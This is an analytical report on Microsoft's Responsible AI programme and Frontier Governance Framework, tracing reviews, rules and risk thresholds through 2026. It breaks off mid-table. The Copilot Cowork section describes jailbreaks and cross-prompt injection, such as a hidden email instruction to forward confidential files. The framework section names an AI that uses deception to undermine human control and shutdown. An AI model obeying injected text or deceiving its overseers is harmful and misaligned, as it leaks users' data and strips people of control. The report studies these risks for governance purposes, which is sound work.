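# Microsoft's responsible AI programme and its frontier safety framework: did early process prepare the company for catastrophic risk?

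## Microsoft's AI governance from 2016 to 2026

Microsoft has had some form of internal oversight for artificial intelligence since 2016 or 2017. This system is now called the Responsible AI programme, and it consists of the principles, written rules, reviews and staff through which the company governs the AI products it builds and sells. In February 2025 Microsoft added a much narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework. It covers only the company's most capable models, and only dangers large enough to threaten national security or public safety, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or highly destructive cyberattacks.

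The two policies deal mostly with different kinds of harm. Present-day harm is the damage that AI systems already cause in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, abusive content or fraud. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a fraud case from 2025, in which the company's Digital Crimes Unit worked with police in several countries to break up a tech-support scam whose operators used AI to target older adults. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage to society, either because someone misuses a model or because people lose control of it. For example, Microsoft's revised *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates a model as high risk if it could give someone with an ordinary science education real help in making and releasing a known biological weapon.

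Investigators can count the victims of a scam, and a company can change its product after the first complaints. A catastrophe may come without a useful early warning, so a developer has to look for the dangerous ability before anyone has used it. The two kinds of harm sometimes overlap, as with cyberattacks, where the same model might help a petty thief this year and someone attacking a power grid later.

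Did years of reviewing products for present-day harm give Microsoft the staff, habits and authority to handle catastrophic risk, or did the company have to build that capacity from scratch under pressure from public pledges, new laws and stronger models?

Much of the evidence is Microsoft's own account of itself. The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft releases the Tay chatbot and withdraws it within days |
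| 2016 or 2017 | Aether, a committee on AI and ethics, begins |
| 2018 | Microsoft adopts six AI principles |
| 2019 | Office of Responsible AI; first Responsible AI Standard |
| June 2022 | Second Standard, which Microsoft makes public |
| May 2024 | Microsoft signs the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| October 2025 | New contract with OpenAI frees Microsoft to pursue its own frontier work |
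| November 2025 | Microsoft forms its superintelligence team |
| February 2026 | Revised Frontier Governance Framework |
| 2026 | Re-engineered Responsible AI Standard |

### From Tay to a rulebook

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and learned from what they wrote. Users discovered that they could get it to repeat whatever they typed, and it soon posted hateful messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

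The technology magazine IT Pro, in *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, describes the episode as a wake-up call for a company that until then had few internal processes for governing AI. It traces Microsoft's later policies to an article that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, published in Slate about three months after Tay's withdrawal. This outside interpretation is plausible, but the short histories of the programme by Microsoft and its staff do not mention Tay, so the evidence that Tay led to the policies is mostly the timing.

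The first institution was Aether, whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, founded the committee with Brad Smith, the company's president. Sources differ on whether it began in 2016 or 2017. The *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website gives 2016 as the founding year but calls 2017 the committee's first year. Microsoft's overview of its responsible AI work gives 2017 as the launch date, while its 2020 document *Our approach to responsible AI* gives 2016 as the year the committee was established. Perhaps Horvitz and Smith agreed on the committee in 2016 and it started work in 2017. The difference matters little, though the earlier date would give Microsoft a slightly longer head start.

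In 2018 Microsoft settled on six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Aether could advise on how to apply them but could not enforce its advice, and according to IT Pro this soon became a problem. Microsoft responded by creating the Office of Responsible AI to write company-wide rules and run the central reviews of sensitive products. IT Pro dates the office to 2018, but Horvitz's website gives 2019, which fits better with IT Pro's own statement that Natasha Crampton had led the office since July 2019.

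The office's rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the principles into requirements for product teams. Its first version launched inside the company in the autumn of 2019, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft's updated framework for building secure AI systems*. But several months later, Crampton told IT Pro that her team was still piloting the Standard with some groups and that she expected it to reach the whole company in 2021. The second version followed in June 2022, and this time Microsoft (2022) published the text and invited comment.

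Microsoft most recently rewrote the Standard in 2026. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the new version is organised around the separate layers of an AI product (the model, the platform that serves it and the application on top) and Microsoft's part in developing or deploying each. Microsoft says it made the change because older rules were written for one model with one defined use, whereas an AI agent may combine several models with outside tools, remember earlier sessions and take actions on a user's behalf. The company also says that its experience of building the programme "for nearly a decade" is helping it to adapt, which is the first of the two answers to the question above.

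### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling such models. The developer names the dangerous abilities it will watch for, describes how it will test for them, and sets the level at which an ability becomes unacceptable without further protection. It also commits to a response if a model reaches that level, which might be tightening security around the model, training it to refuse certain requests or, in the extreme case, keeping it off the market. These commitments are valuable largely because the company makes them before it has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

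A product reviewer starts from an intended use. If a bank wants to screen loan applications with AI, for example, the reviewer asks who might unfairly lose access to credit. Someone applying a frontier framework starts from the model and asks what the most dangerous users could do with it, before anyone has settled on a use. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) makes much the same distinction, leaving risks that depend heavily on use, place and local law to the older responsible AI programme.

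Microsoft's framework came out of an international pledge. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the British announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

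The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, centred on a promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France was to host in early 2025. Signatories undertook to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They were to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks back below the thresholds.

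The remaining promises concerned accountability. Companies agreed to assign roles and resources to this work, to report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and to explain how outsiders such as governments and academics helped check it. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but agreed to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

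The pledge was a weak obligation. It was voluntary, carried no penalty and let each company choose its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate". It also did not define a severe risk. Governments came closer to a definition at the end of the summit, when 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds and cited AI that could help someone build biological and chemical weapons as an example, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promise but said in the British announcement that regulation would have to accompany it. The pledge did set a deadline and list what a framework should contain, so outsiders could check a company's published framework against both.

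Some signatories had less to do than others. Anna Makanju of OpenAI pointed out in the same announcement that her company had adopted its Preparedness Framework, a document of this type, the year before. On the day it signed, Microsoft presented the pledge as a continuation of its older work. Brad Smith said the company had begun work on a "principled and human-centered approach" to AI in 2016, and that the new commitments acknowledged that safety frameworks must also address risks at the frontier.

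The frontier safety framework that followed in February 2025 had a different origin. Microsoft wrote that the framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, but also described it as integrated with the company's broader governance programme. The first version tracked three dangerous capabilities. A year later Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation, explaining in the change log that the update followed new rules in the European Union, California and New York.

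### Seller and developer

Microsoft sells AI models trained by other companies, above all OpenAI, its partner since 2019, and also trains its own models under the name MAI. Its responsibilities differ between the two. OpenAI makes the early decisions about training and testing its models, and has itself signed the Seoul commitments. Microsoft then decides whether to offer those models, in which products and with what safeguards. For MAI models, Microsoft is responsible for everything from the first training run onwards, which is the situation a frontier framework mainly addresses.

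For years the first role dominated. In January 2025 Microsoft restated the terms of its partnership with OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, such as the Copilot assistant. OpenAI's programming interface, through which other firms' software calls the models, was exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

The same partnership restricted what Microsoft could build. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, reported that the contract had barred the company from its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks. It had also capped the size of any model Microsoft trained, measured in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined in March 2024 to run the Microsoft AI division,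 told them that this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reported that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, and according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the ban was to last until 2030.

The companies' own statements confirm only part of this. On 28 October 2025 they announced a new agreement under which Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties" (Microsoft, 2025). The word "now" implies that it was barred from doing so before. The announcement omits the old cap on model size, so the evidence for the cap is Goldman and Kahn's reporting, which gives no figure.

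Under the new agreement, a ceiling on computing power still applies if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared that AGI exists, but the ceiling is well above what developers were using for the leading models of the time. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and left it with a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion. In April 2026 the two companies loosened the arrangement again. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026).

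On 6 November 2025, nine days after the October agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman proposed a restrained version, built for particular fields such as medicine and always under human control. He wrote there that nobody he had met, including safety researchers, "has a reassuring answer" to the question of how to guarantee that such a system is safe. He told Goldman and Kahn that developers should go "as fast as possible" as long as they avoided harm, and that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on the path to the frontier.

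Microsoft had therefore published its framework more than eight months before it was free to pursue AGI on its own. This may have been foresight, or a promise that required little while the contract kept the company's own models small. The promise became more concrete on 2 June 2026, when the division released a reasoning model to selected customers. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a medium-sized model with about a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which 35 billion are active at a time. Microsoft's engineers trained it from scratch, without using the outputs of other developers' models as training data. By Microsoft's figures, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a demanding test of software engineering.

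## How Microsoft's responsible AI reviews and rules work

The two main parts of Microsoft's Responsible AI programme are a central review for products that could seriously harm someone and a rulebook for AI products in general. Aether started the review and helped write the rulebook. Nearly all the public evidence on how they work comes from Microsoft and its staff.

### From Aether to the Office of Responsible AI

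Horvitz and Smith wanted Aether to bring together specialists in AI, ethics, law and policy from across the company to recommend policies. In 2020 IT Pro listed engineers, salespeople, researchers and someone from the chief economist's office among Aether's members. The committee did much of its work through working groups, each led by experts in its subject. Microsoft says there are six of these groups, organised around its AI principles, and that they produce tools and guidance for product teams.

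In 2017 the Sensitive Uses working group proposed criteria for identifying AI projects that needed special scrutiny before release, and Aether set up a committee to review those projects. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the group took its hardest and newest cases to the full Aether committee. If a case raised a question that the company had not settled, Aether put it to the Senior Leadership Team, Microsoft's top executives, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. Aether's advice was not binding until the executives acted on it.

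In 2019 Microsoft moved the Sensitive Uses reviews from Aether to the new Office of Responsible AI. The office also took charge of the company's work with governments on AI policy and of the Responsible AI Standard, which the office's staff wrote with Aether's experts. The office's head, Crampton, had been Aether's chief counsel. Aether kept an advisory role, which has included studying some models before release.

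A permanent department with the power to set requirements now supported the reviews. The move also put the people who judge Microsoft's products in the same office as those who try to shape the laws on those products.

### The Sensitive Uses review

A project needs a Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as immigration status or access to credit, housing, education or healthcare
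- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights, such as privacy, freedom of movement or peaceful assembly

Microsoft's examples are software that decides which patients get care first, safety alarms in factories, and cameras in public places that might deter people from gathering. Horvitz describes the criteria on his website as remarkably stable since 2017. They cover misuse as well as intended use, so a model that could help someone build a weapon would seem to meet the injury criterion. But they don't distinguish a product that might injure one person from one that might injure thousands.

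Microsoft has also described the threshold in different ways. The description on Eric Horvitz's website requires "a significant probability" of harm, whereas the one in the company's recent reports requires only that foreseeable use or misuse could cause it. The difference matters little for a loan-screening tool, but the older wording might leave out unlikely, terrible outcomes.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organisations, divides the review into identification, assessment and mitigation. In the first stage, an employee who thinks a project meets one of the criteria reports it through a central online tool. The employee might be an engineer working on a new product or a salesperson handling a customer's request. The report then goes to a Responsible AI Champion, a colleague in the same part of the company with extra training in the rules.

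Teams also discover sensitive uses while completing other paperwork. In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft says the developers of Copilot for Security, an assistant for people who defend computer networks, realised during a routine impact assessment that their product might be a sensitive use. They submitted it early in development, and the Sensitive Uses team confirmed that it needed a review.

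In the assessment stage, the champion works with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team to establish the facts and consider the effects on individuals and society. They also search earlier cases and can apply the same guidance if Microsoft has already decided a similar one. The champion takes the case to a group of specialists if there is no similar decision or if more expertise is needed. On the training page, this group is still Aether's working group, but the company's reports since 2024 refer to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members come from research, policy and engineering and have expertise in human rights, social science, privacy or security.

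Like case law, this use of precedent lets the office deal quickly with familiar requests and save its experts for new ones. Microsoft (2021) gave these new cases as the reason for having a review at all, since no fixed set of rules could anticipate every case. But relying on precedent is risky when the technology changes quickly, because a decision about a chatbot that answers questions may be a poor guide to one that can also send emails and spend money.

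According to the training page, the specialists can refer difficult cases to the full Aether committee, which advises the Senior Leadership Team, and the executives decide cases that are both new and high-impact.

The review usually ends with a list of conditions. Reviewers can ask for technical safeguards, staff training or a narrower project, and they can advise a team to stop. They can also approve only part of a request. When a law enforcement agency wanted face recognition, they rejected its use at traffic stops but allowed a trial inside prisons.

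Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives a more typical example, Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. The reviewers worried most that it would mention findings the radiologist had not made, or leave out where in the body a finding was. To meet their requirements, the developers switched the tool off by default and blocked every draft from the patient's record until a radiologist had approved it. They then tried it on 40,000 reports with more than 100 radiologists before a wider release.

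Microsoft has published these figures on the number of cases:

| Period | Submissions | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | Over 200 | No figure |
| 2023 | 300 | Nearly 70% generative AI |
| 2024 | No figure | 77% generative AI |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | Over 30% agentic AI |
| Total, 2019 to mid-2026 | Over 1,900 | |

Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The yearly number of submissions has grown by about half since 2023. Microsoft gave a total of about 900 in its 2024 report, so more than half of all submissions have arrived since then. These figures count everything employees submitted and may include projects that turned out not to need a full review.

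Nearly 30 percent of the cases in the latest year were custom systems for particular customers. Of those, about a fifth were for healthcare and life sciences and a tenth for financial services. The agentic share is slightly uncertain because one summary page of Microsoft's 2026 report applies the 30 percent figure to a different set of reviews. The detailed section, which applies it to Sensitive Uses cases and lists the kinds of system covered, is probably right.

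### Copilot Cowork under review

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent in Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office software. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork carries it out, for example by sending emails with attachments or rearranging a calendar. Microsoft put Cowork through a Sensitive Uses review before releasing it in 2026 and has published a short account of the review.

According to Microsoft, Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities. Acting on someone's behalf is not one of the three criteria, and the company does not explain which of them Cowork met. Perhaps the reviewers thought an agent with access to a person's work email could cause several of the harms on the list. If so, they extended criteria from 2017 to a technology that hardly existed then, which is some evidence that the old process can adapt.

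The Sensitive Uses team drew up a list of risks with Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses. One risk was jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. Another was cross-prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an attacker might send an email containing a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. The other risks were harmful content and unreliability.

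Cowork's developers then built tests for these risks. The only result Microsoft has published is that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" while the product still performed well. Microsoft gave no score, pass mark or baseline, so outsiders can't judge how safe Cowork was when it went on sale.

Microsoft has been more forthcoming about other products. In 2024 it reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had tried to make Microsoft's Designer image generator illustrate false political stories. About 12 percent of the 275 images were problematic. Microsoft improved its filters and ran NewsGuard's prompts again, and the share fell to 3.6 percent. Retesting on prompts that the engineers have already seen overstates the improvement, but Microsoft did disclose what it changed and how much the results improved.

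Cowork also has several safeguards. The agent has only the access that its user already has. It refuses to assess an employee's performance or to profile people by characteristics such as race, warns the user about suspected injection attempts, and labels its work as AI-assisted. The user has to approve an action before Cowork sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. This exception makes the product more convenient, but a person who words a request broadly may not see each step before it happens.

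Microsoft first offered Cowork in late March 2026 to customers in its early-access Frontier program, which is separate from the Frontier Governance Framework. It released the product generally in June, with a public document on its uses and limits. So the review led to specific design choices and a gradual launch. Microsoft does not describe any point at which the reviewers delayed the product or overruled its developers.

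### The Standard from 2019 to 2025

The Sensitive Uses review deals with exceptional cases, and the Responsible AI Standard sets the rules for ordinary ones. The first version of the Standard spread slowly. Its pilot was almost five months old when Crampton spoke to IT Pro in early 2020, and the magazine reported that most of the company's AI policies were still in a pilot phase. In January 2021 Microsoft was still collecting comments for the second version and preparing to introduce it worldwide. The whole company may not have worked to a settled text until about 2022, so the programme's head start is shorter than the 2019 date suggests.

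Microsoft (2022) lists 17 goals under the six AI principles. Accountability has five goals, while fairness, transparency, and reliability and safety have three each. The two goals on privacy and security and the one on inclusiveness only require teams to follow other company policies. Nine goals apply to all AI systems, and whether the others apply depends on what a system does. One fairness goal, for example, covers only systems that help allocate resources or opportunities in areas such as jobs, housing or insurance.

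Microsoft's review process starts with an impact assessment, which a team must write while it is deciding what its product will be. The assessment records who will use the product, whom it could affect and what might go wrong. Named reviewers must approve it before development begins. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds a new use, and before each new stage of release.

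The assessment also sorts uses by how much control they need. Sensitive uses go to the Office of Responsible AI. Restricted uses have special rules, which the office defines and updates. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, also lists unsupported uses, which are foreseeable uses that the team has not designed or tested the system for. After the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour, Microsoft added restricted uses to match.

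Goal A5, on human oversight, is a good illustration of how the Standard gets from a principle to evidence that someone can check:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Principle | Accountability |
| Goal A5 | People can oversee and control the system in an informed way |
| A5.1 | Name the people who will run, oversee and troubleshoot the system, and record them in the impact assessment |
| A5.2 | Work out what they need in order to understand the system, interrupt or override it, and avoid trusting it too much; document the features that will help them |
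| A5.3 | Build those features, or advise the outside company that controls the design |
| A5.4 | Choose a method and a measure for testing whether people can really do this in realistic conditions |
| A5.5 | Set the results that the system should reach before release |
| A5.6 | Test a nearly finished version and record the results |
| A5.7 | If it falls short, agree a written plan with the reviewers for managing the gap until the team can close it |

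For an agent that writes emails, the team might ask volunteers to supervise it, then plant a few mistaken messages and count how many the volunteers stop. The team should finish with a list of responsible people, a description of the controls, a target and a test result.

The product team chooses that target, although reviewers can object. Missing it does not automatically keep a product off the market, but under A5.7 the team must consult its reviewers about a plan for handling the shortfall, and also the Office of Responsible AI if the use is sensitive. Some other rules are stricter. If evidence shows that a product does not work for one of its intended uses, the team must withdraw that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the product.

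This flexibility is reasonable for most present-day harms. A speech recogniser that works slightly worse for some accents may still be worth releasing while engineers improve it, provided customers know. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose severe risks stay above a threshold is firmer. Years of practice with the 2022 Standard would have taught Microsoft's staff how to set targets, run tests and keep records, but under the Standard's wording a missed target usually leads to negotiation.

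In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI. They follow a scheme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which an organisation maps, measures and manages its risks under policies that assign responsibility for each task. Teams that built on an existing model had to study what its developer had disclosed about it, then look for further risks in their own product. If Microsoft classed a product as high-risk, testers from outside the product team had to attack it. Senior experts reviewed the results before launch and could demand more work.

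The developers of Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom chatbots, went through this process in 2023. They found that the chatbots might make statements with no basis in the documents they were meant to draw on. Microsoft reports that the pass rate on relevant questions rose from 88.6 to 95.7 percent after the developers rewrote the model's standing instructions. The example shows the intended sequence of finding a risk, measuring it, making a change and measuring again.

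Microsoft extended these reviews in 2024. According to its 2025 report, they covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, its own family of small language models. The extended reviews are a clearer precursor to frontier safety work than the 2022 text, because reviewers were now examining models as well as finished products. Microsoft also introduced a central software tool to hold the paperwork, and over 2024 and 2025 it issued extra guidance on topics including AI systems that remember earlier conversations or operate a computer.

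From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or almost 50 a week. To handle that many, it relies partly on automatic sorting. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software assigns requirements based on the product's level of risk, so people without special training don't have to judge the risk themselves. But a mistake in the answers could result in requirements that are too light for a dangerous product. Microsoft says it has added quality checks but doesn't report how many errors they catch.

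Some of these products also went through a Sensitive Uses review, but Microsoft does not publish how many. Even if all of that year's roughly 450 sensitive cases involved generative AI, about four in five generative releases would have had only the ordinary review.

### The 2026 rewrite

The 2026 Standard has separate chapters for developing and deploying AI. The Developer Chapter applies to AI technology that Microsoft builds, including systems made to order for a customer. The new Deployer Chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application, either among its own staff or on its websites and in its products. Because Microsoft knows less about how these applications work, teams have to study the developer's documentation, assess the risks of their own planned use and write down why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. They also need a way to halt the application and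 a plan for incidents.

The Developer Chapter is organised around three layers of technology: models, platform services, and applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Agents have no separate layer because they can be part of any of the three. An application may contain models from several companies, so a Microsoft product that uses an OpenAI model still falls under the rules for developers.

Each layer has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means finding out whether it has abilities or uses that call for extra care. If it does, the team must also meet scenario requirements, which cover particular situations, including frontier models, agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. For sensitive conversations, for instance, developers must discourage human-like behaviour in a chatbot and help users avoid emotional entanglement with it, with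 stronger protection for young people.

This design lets Microsoft change the rules for one kind of system without reopening the whole Standard, which is useful when the technology moves quickly. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the rewrite. The design also connects the older programme to the newer Frontier Governance Framework. Microsoft writes that a team following the Standard's core and scenario requirements for a frontier model should arrive at the same expectations as under the framework. But Microsoft published the framework first and fitted the Standard to it afterwards, so the connection shows how the two policies work together now but is weak evidence that the earlier rules produced the later ones.

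The text of the 2026 Standard does not appear to be public. When Microsoft announced the change, it directed readers to its transparency report, which describes the structure but does not reproduce the requirements. The latest full version available to outsiders is from 2022, and Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples even from that one. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether a team that misses a safety target in 2026 has to stop or can still agree a plan and carry on.

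### Who is accountable

Responsibility runs from product teams up to the board. Champions, a role Microsoft created in 2020, form the lowest level. Managers nominate them from engineering and sales groups, and the champions do this work on top of their normal jobs. They explain the rules, help colleagues apply them and pass difficult questions upwards. Microsoft describes their task as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing".

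Lead champions and a division lead coordinate this work in each large part of the company. A corporate vice president above them is accountable for whether the division follows the rules. These vice presidents sit on the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Crampton reports to Smith, as she explained in a 2023 post for Microsoft. At the top, the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee receives regular reports and gives guidance.

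The Senior Leadership Team still makes the final decision on the most sensitive and unusual cases. The Council and the board committee seem to oversee the programme as a whole, and Microsoft does not describe either as voting on individual products.

The arrangement gives each division a senior person who has to answer for failures, which Aether alone could not do. Crampton wrote in 2023 that Microsoft had copied the arrangement from its privacy, security and accessibility programmes, after learning that a single specialist team would not be enough. But many of the people responsible for caution are also responsible for products, and a vice president whose division is late with a launch has reasons to accept a plan to close a safety gap later. The Office of Responsible AI partly offsets this pressure, but it is also part of the company's management.

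Most of the people who work on responsible AI at Microsoft do so part-time. In 2023 nearly 350 employees had responsible AI duties, and 129 of them worked on it full-time. By the end of that year the total had passed 400. Microsoft also reports that 99 percent of all staff have completed a company ethics course that covers responsible AI. The course may help employees recognise cases they should report, but the completion rate doesn't measure how many do.

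### What outsiders cannot see

Microsoft reports more than 1,900 submissions to its Sensitive Uses review but does not publish their outcomes. Horvitz's website mentions customer projects that the company declined or limited, and the training page says reviewers have sometimes advised teams not to proceed. Neither gives a number, so readers cannot tell whether refusals are rare or common.

A refusal rate alone would not settle the matter, because a low rate could mean either that the reviewers are weak or that teams have learned not to propose things the reviewers would reject. Telling these apart would require knowing how often reviews changed products, how often executives overruled the specialists, and how many products shipped with a safety target still unmet. It would also help to know how many sensitive projects nobody reported, though Microsoft itself may not know this.

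Microsoft's detailed examples do not show how often a Sensitive Uses review stops a release. Copilot for Security, Copilot's voice feature, Smart Impression, Copilot Health and Copilot Cowork all went through such a review, and Microsoft released all of them. But Microsoft chose which cases to describe, and a company has little reason to publicise a product it abandoned.

Independent auditors provide the one outside check. They have certified Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Foundry, the company's platform for building AI systems, against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certifications are decent evidence that the procedures exist and that staff follow them, but they do not show what Microsoft's reviewers decided or whether those reviewers have ever stopped a product that the company badly wanted to sell.

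## How the Frontier Governance Framework works

Microsoft has published both versions of its Frontier Governance Framework in full, unlike the 2026 Standard. Outsiders can check exactly what the company has committed to do with its most capable models, but the documents are not evidence that staff have done it.

Under the current version, from February 2026, Microsoft screens a model with general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If the model looks unusually capable, specialists study whether it could help cause a catastrophe and rate the danger as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must lower any high or critical rating before senior executives may approve a release.

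### Five dangers and how Microsoft models them

Microsoft tracks five high-risk capabilities:

- **Weapons:** giving significant help to someone who wants to develop and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- **Cyber:** giving significant help to someone who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks
- **Autonomy:** completing expert-level tasks alone, including AI research
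- **Loss of control:** undermining human control, for example through deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale

Autonomy is dangerous mainly because a model that can do AI research unaided could bring on the other dangers sooner.

The list contains only abilities that Microsoft thinks could emerge in the short to medium term. The company says it looks for further candidates through open-ended testing, talks with outside experts, and reviews of research and incidents. In 2025, it wrote only that it was studying other possible risks, and the added detail addresses a common weakness in such frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks for the research group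 SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks.

For each capability on the list, Microsoft builds a risk model, which describes how an AI model's help could lead to real damage. It covers who the attacker might be, how AI could help or hinder the attack, and how likely and severe the result would be. It also identifies technical bottlenecks, the difficult steps an attacker would have to get past.

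Microsoft uses the bottlenecks to rule out scenarios early. If an attack depends on writing complex software and a model is bad at that, testers can set the scenario aside. Microsoft bases its detailed tests on the remaining scenarios. It does not include any of the risk models in the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it chose the right bottlenecks.

### The leading indicator assessment

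The first screen is the leading indicator assessment. Microsoft runs it on any model covered by the frontier-model rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act and newer statutes in California and New York. It also runs the assessment after substantial fine-tuning, which means further training that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

A model built by another company comes under the framework only if Microsoft fine-tunes it. Microsoft says the framework governs its own, "first party", model development, so an OpenAI or Anthropic model that it merely hosts is not covered. When Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power the other developer used, it sets the fine-tuning limit at a third of 10^25 FLOPs. This default is stricter than the ordinary rule for any base model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs.

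A limit based on computing power can still miss important changes. It takes very little computation to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so fine-tuning could make a model much more dangerous without coming near the one-third limit.

The screen covers six general abilities that Microsoft considers precursors to the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
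- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

A benchmark qualifies for the screen only if the best models typically score below 70 percent on it. It must also measure a general ability, rather than an application such as predicting financial markets, and contain enough questions that random variation in a model's answers won't distort the score.

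Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, which allows the company to pause partway through training. It repeats the screen when that phase ends, and again after post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour, and before release. It then screens the model at least every six months, because new tools and further training can improve a model already in use.

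Any model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" goes on to closer study. Microsoft does not say what score would show this.

### The deeper capability assessment

In the deeper capability assessment, specialists test directly for the dangerous abilities. They must record their methods, assumptions and results, and any doubts about whether the tests were valid.

Testers also have to make a serious attempt at elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers asked badly. To tell the difference, testers can fine-tune it for the task, improve their instructions, connect it to software tools or have several copies work as a team. They should put in about as much effort as the attackers in the risk model could, so testers imitating a government's hackers would have to try much harder than those imitating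 a lone amateur.

Experts inside Microsoft who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outsiders. Some outsiders test the model directly, while others only review Microsoft's own tests. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft says it worked over the previous year with eight firms and government institutes that have expertise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The figure covers its AI products in general, so it is unclear how many of the eight took part in assessments under the framework.

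Besides test results, assessors rating a model may consider the finished product's safeguards and social institutions that could prevent or limit an attack. They also consider how much the model adds to what people can already get from existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### The four risk levels

Microsoft rates the model separately on each capability before applying safeguards. The table abbreviates the thresholds. An "expert" in the weapons column is someone with PhD-level education in a relevant field.

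| Level | Weapons | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses, or gives only public information | Helps to gather public information, but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as software jobs that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with a known weapon | Partly automates the planning of simple scams and intrusions for a low-skilled attacker | Does software jobs worth a few hours of human work, but needs help with complex errors |
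| High | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new weapon, or a person with a general science education meaningful help with a known one | Gives a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Does general work worth several days and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
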